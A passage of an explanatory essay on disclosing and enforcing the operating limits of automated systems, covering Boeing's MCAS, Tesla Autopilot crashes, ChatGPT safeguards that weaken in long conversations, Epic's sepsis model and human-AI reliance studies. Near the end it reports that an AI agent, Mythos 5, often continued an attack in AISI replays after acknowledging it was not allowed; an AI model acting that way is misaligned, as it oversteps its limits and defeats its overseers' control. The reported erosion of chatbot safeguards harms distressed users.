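MCAS falls under the first and fourth items. The FAA must also ensure that flight manuals describe systems covered by the first item and tell crews what to do when those systems fail. A company that knowingly breaks these duties faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. A person who knowingly makes false statements about such matters on a company's behalf loses any airline pilot certificate they hold.

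The act covers two parts of the five-part statement well: the failure and the measurement behind the safety claim. It doesn't require a statement of the distance between normal operation and failure. The information goes to the FAA, and some of it to crews, but not to the public.

In January 2024 the FAA proposed a rule to carry out the act. Companies would have three business days to report any new information that materially changed an earlier submission, and they would have to report it to the FAA itself rather than to company employees acting on its behalf. A change like the one from 0.55 to 2.5 degrees would probably have qualified. The FAA expected the extra cost to be minimal because companies already submit most of this information, though they don't always label it as safety-critical.

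The rule was still unfinished in March 2026, when the agency renewed its interim policy for the second time. The policy, FAA's *Submittal and Disclosure of Safety Critical Information*, describes how applicants can identify safety-critical information in their certification plans, but says it does not have the force of law. FAA's *Recently Published Rulemaking Documents* (2026), a list updated on 15 September, contains no final disclosure rule, although it covers only recent items. Almost six years after the act told the FAA to impose a disclosure duty, manufacturers therefore still appear to have no binding rule to follow.

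### Driver assistance outside its stated conditions

Boeing's pilots lacked information about MCAS, but Tesla owners had a manual that limited Autopilot's steering function to highways and limited-access roads, with a fully attentive driver. Autopilot steers and controls speed under the driver's supervision. In May 2016, a Tesla Model S using it hit a lorry crossing a road near Williston, Florida, killing the Tesla's driver. The NTSB concluded that Tesla hadn't designed the system for this road, which had cross traffic, but a driver might have thought that a numbered US highway counted as a highway. Over 37 minutes of Autopilot use, the car detected the driver's hands on the wheel for only 25 seconds.

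In 2017 the NTSB recommended that Tesla and five other manufacturers add safeguards restricting their driver-assistance systems to the conditions they were designed for. It also asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, to develop a way to check those safeguards. The other five manufacturers replied, but Tesla had not formally responded more than two years later.

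In March 2019 a Tesla Model 3 hit a crossing lorry in Delray Beach, Florida, about ten seconds after its driver switched on Autopilot, and the driver died. Among the contributing factors, the NTSB listed Tesla's failure to restrict Autopilot to the conditions it was designed for (its operational design domain) and NHTSA's failure to develop a way to check that manufacturers impose such restrictions. Tesla's position was that an operational design domain doesn't restrict a system that a driver supervises, because the driver decides where to use it.

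Enforcing the limit was technically possible, since General Motors' Super Cruise works only on roads that the company has mapped. But restricting Autopilot by road type would not have prevented every crash. In March 2018 a Tesla steered into a damaged barrier on a motorway in Mountain View, California, while its driver was apparently playing a game on his phone. The road type was suitable, but the driver was not paying attention as the system required, and attention is harder to detect than a car's location.

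NHTSA opened an investigation of Tesla in 2021 and found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by drivers appeared to play a role. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about 2 million cars, while disputing the agency's analysis. The recall's software update added more prominent alerts, extra checks when drivers used the steering function away from controlled-access roads, and suspensions for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. It didn't block the function on unsuitable roads. In April 2024 NHTSA opened another inquiry into whether the update was adequate, partly because crashes had continued.

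In August 2025 a Florida jury held Tesla one-third responsible for a fatal 2019 crash in Key Largo, where a car on Autopilot drove through a T-junction, and ordered it to pay about $243 million. Tesla argued that the driver was at fault because he was pressing the accelerator and reaching for his phone. In December 2025 California's motor vehicle department adopted a judge's finding that the name "Autopilot" misled buyers, and Tesla stopped using it in marketing there early in 2026. Tesla also stopped including the old steering function with new cars in the United States. The driver-supervised system it sells instead is also meant for city streets, so the limit on road type, which Tesla never enforced, has largely disappeared for new buyers.

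### A chatbot limit without a number

On 26 August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide in April, sued OpenAI over his long conversations with ChatGPT. The same day, OpenAI published *Helping people when they need it most*. The company wrote that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges, and that parts of a model's safety training may degrade as a conversation gets longer. For example, ChatGPT might first refer someone to a suicide hotline, but after many messages give an answer that its safeguards should prevent.

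The statement names a condition, the length of the conversation, and a failure, but it gives no number of messages, failure rate or test, so a parent or a school couldn't derive a limit from it. OpenAI presented the weakness as something it had learned over time, which suggests it knew of the problem before telling the public. The company disputes that ChatGPT caused the death.

In October 2025 OpenAI reported in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* that an updated version of GPT-5 behaved as intended in 91 percent of a set of difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, compared with 77 percent for the earlier version. The company estimated reliability at more than 95 percent in challenging long conversations, but it did not show how reliability changes with length, as researchers have done for long texts. OpenAI also estimated that 0.15 percent of users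 active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, which is about 1.2 million of its 800 million weekly users. Multiplying the 1.2 million by the failure rate would be misleading because OpenAI chose the test conversations for their difficulty.

Other measures act on the conversation directly. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025 and began sending some sensitive conversations to models that reason for longer before answering. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to remind known minors at least every three hours that they are talking to a machine and should take a break. The three-hour interval is public, but lawmakers didn't derive it from a measured point of failure. A hard stop would be riskier than a reminder because it could cut off someone in distress while they are asking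 for help.

### A sepsis model at its vendor and in hospitals

Epic Systems, which sells electronic health records, supplied hospitals with a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection that doctors need to treat early. In its documents, Epic reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the probability that the model ranks a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

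*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles et al., 2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and measured an AUC of 0.63. At an alert threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model flagged 6,971 stays, of which 843 involved sepsis. Doctors would have had to assess about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. The model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 stays with sepsis, or 67 percent.

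Epic objected that hospitals are supposed to tune the model before they use it. A hospital that relied on the published AUC could easily have missed this important operating condition. The figures also depend on the definition of sepsis and on when the model makes its prediction. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024), Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues found an AUC of about 0.87 when they counted predictions from the whole hospital stay. It fell to 0.62 for predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis, and to roughly chance for those made before doctors showed signs of suspecting it. A model can score well by reacting to orders for tests and antibiotics from a doctor who already suspects sepsis and doesn't need an alert.

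The model was useful in at least one hospital, where Tarabichi, Cheng and colleagues (2022) randomised 598 emergency patients so that doctors and pharmacists saw the model's alerts for some and not for others. The median time to antibiotics was 2.3 hours with the alerts and 3.0 hours without them. This result was obtained with that hospital's staff and workflow. Epic later revised the model and recommended that hospitals train it on their own data before using it, making explicit an earlier assumption about local conditions.

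### Experiments with people who learn where a system errs

In *Beyond Accuracy* (2019), Bansal, Nushi and colleagues studied whether people can learn an AI system's weak points by working with it. Online workers judged whether products on an imaginary assembly line were defective. They could accept the AI's advice, which earned 4 cents if it was right and cost 16 cents if it was wrong, or do the work themselves for no gain or loss. The AI was right 80 percent of the time, so always accepting its advice would earn an average of 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0 cents per product.

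Nobody told the workers where the AI failed. They did better when its errors followed a simple rule, such as failing on all products of one shape and colour, and when it failed consistently. For example, two AIs might both be right on 80 of 100 products. One fails on every product in a recognisable group of 20, so a worker who knows this accepts the other 80 and earns $3.20. The other fails on half of a recognisable group of 40, so the worker does best to avoid the whole group and earns only $2.40. A stated limit is therefore more useful when the failures beyond it are predictable.

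In a companion study, *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019), Bansal and colleagues found that updating an AI system to a more accurate version can make the human-AI team perform worse if the new version makes errors where the old one did not. Users keep trusting the system in cases where the old version was reliable, which supports the FDA's advice to tell users about updates.

In later experiments, researchers told people about an AI's errors directly. In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023), Cabrera, Perer and Hong gave 225 participants short descriptions of how an AI performed on particular groups of cases. Participants spotted fake reviews and classified satellite images and birds. The descriptions could improve accuracy, both by helping people catch the AI's mistakes and by making them rely on it more where it performed well.

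The form of the advice matters. Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, used examples and feedback to train people to recognise when an AI was good at finding traffic lights in blurred pictures. The training raised accuracy by about 5 percent. People who received only recommendations on when to trust the AI did worse than those who received neither recommendations nor training. The training helped less on a question-answering task.

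General warnings can also make users reject correct answers along with incorrect ones, which may leave a good system underused. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2025), Bo, Wan and Anderson ran a randomised experiment in which 400 people answered logic questions or estimated quantities in pictures, saw advice from a language model, and answered again. One group's advice came with a disclaimer, another's had uncertain passages highlighted, and a third's did not state the answer outright. These changes reduced reliance on wrong advice, but they generally didn't improve people's ability to tell good advice from bad.

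Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) reported a more encouraging result in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, an experiment with 308 participants. People relied less on wrong answers when the model cited sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. Explanations in general made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Evidence about the particular answer seems to have helped more than a general caution would.

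### What drivers know about their cars

Surveys suggest that many drivers don't know the limits of their cars' driver-assistance systems. McDonald, Carney and McGehee (2018) surveyed owners of recent cars for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety. About 80 percent of those with blind-spot monitoring didn't know its limitations or wrongly believed it could reliably detect vehicles passing at very high speed.

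A system's name also affects what drivers expect of it, even before they read the limits stated in its manual. Teoh (2020) surveyed 2,005 drivers for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, identifying driver-assistance systems only by name. Forty-eight percent thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel while using "Autopilot", compared with at most 33 percent for each of the other four names.

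Regular use doesn't necessarily correct drivers' overestimates of what a system can do. Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli (2022) surveyed about 600 regular users of three driver-assistance systems. Fifty-three percent of Super Cruise users, 42 percent of Autopilot users and 12 percent of users of Nissan's ProPILOT Assist said they were comfortable treating their car as self-driving. With about 200 people per system, each figure could be off by about 7 percentage points. Super Cruise enforces its limit on road type, yet its users were at least as likely as Autopilot's to overestimate the system, which suggests that enforcement can keep a car on suitable roads without teaching its driver the system's limits.

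Longer lists of limitations may not be the remedy. After a driving-simulator experiment, DeGuzman and Donmez (2022) concluded that drivers don't need to learn every limitation, and that training that stresses their responsibility to watch the road is a workable alternative. Such training teaches one simple habit, as does advising chatbot users to give the whole task in a single message.

### How far each kind of evidence goes

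The crashes show that a missing or ignored limit can contribute to deaths, but they don't show how often. Suppose 10 of 100 crashes happened outside a system's stated conditions. If only 2 percent of driving took place there, the crash rate outside the conditions was more than five times the rate inside. If 20 percent did, the rate outside was less than half the rate inside. Crash investigators rarely have these mileage figures. They also mostly study flights and drives that ended badly, so the earlier Lion Air flight is an unusually valuable comparison.

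Experiments have comparison groups, but their tasks are short and mostly harmless. In Bansal and colleagues' task, a worker met about 20 errors in every 100 products and saw the result at once. If a car's steering system fails once in 20,000 miles and its owner uses it for 10,000 miles a year, it will fail about once every two years, which is too rare for the owner to learn from but frequent enough to be dangerous. Results from this assembly-line task therefore probably overstate how well drivers would learn a limit by experience. They may also understate how carefully a trained pilot would treat a clear warning in a manual.

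### When a limit has to be enforced

The accidents and user studies suggest that stating a limit is enough when users can recognise the condition, have time to respond and know what to do instead. For example, a pilot can see that it is dark and avoid using a landing aid approved only for daylight. The accident crews had minutes at most to respond to several simultaneous alarms and, before the first crash, had no description of the system causing them.

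The case for enforcing a limit is stronger when a machine can easily detect the condition, when users are tempted to ignore the limit, or when other people bear the risk. All three apply to driver assistance on roads with cross traffic and to some software. For example, a triage program could refuse to give a score when two readings are missing, which would protect patients even if nobody at the hospital had read the instructions. Asking an AI agent to observe its own limits is less dependable, because in AISI's replays Mythos 5 often continued an attack after acknowledging that it was not allowed.

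But enforcement adds a mechanism that can fail. Flight envelope protection depends on its sensors, and MCAS, which Boeing added to improve handling, crashed two aeroplanes because each time it relied on a single faulty sensor. A lock that wrongly withdraws a driver's steering assistance in a bend could cause the accident it was meant to prevent. The designer has to disclose how the lock can fail and give the user a way to take over.

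Choosing a threshold to enforce also requires some knowledge of where failures begin. A car can use a map to check whether a road has junctions. OpenAI could end every conversation after 50 messages, but unless it published failure rates for conversations of different lengths, nobody outside the company could tell whether that limit was too strict or came far too late.
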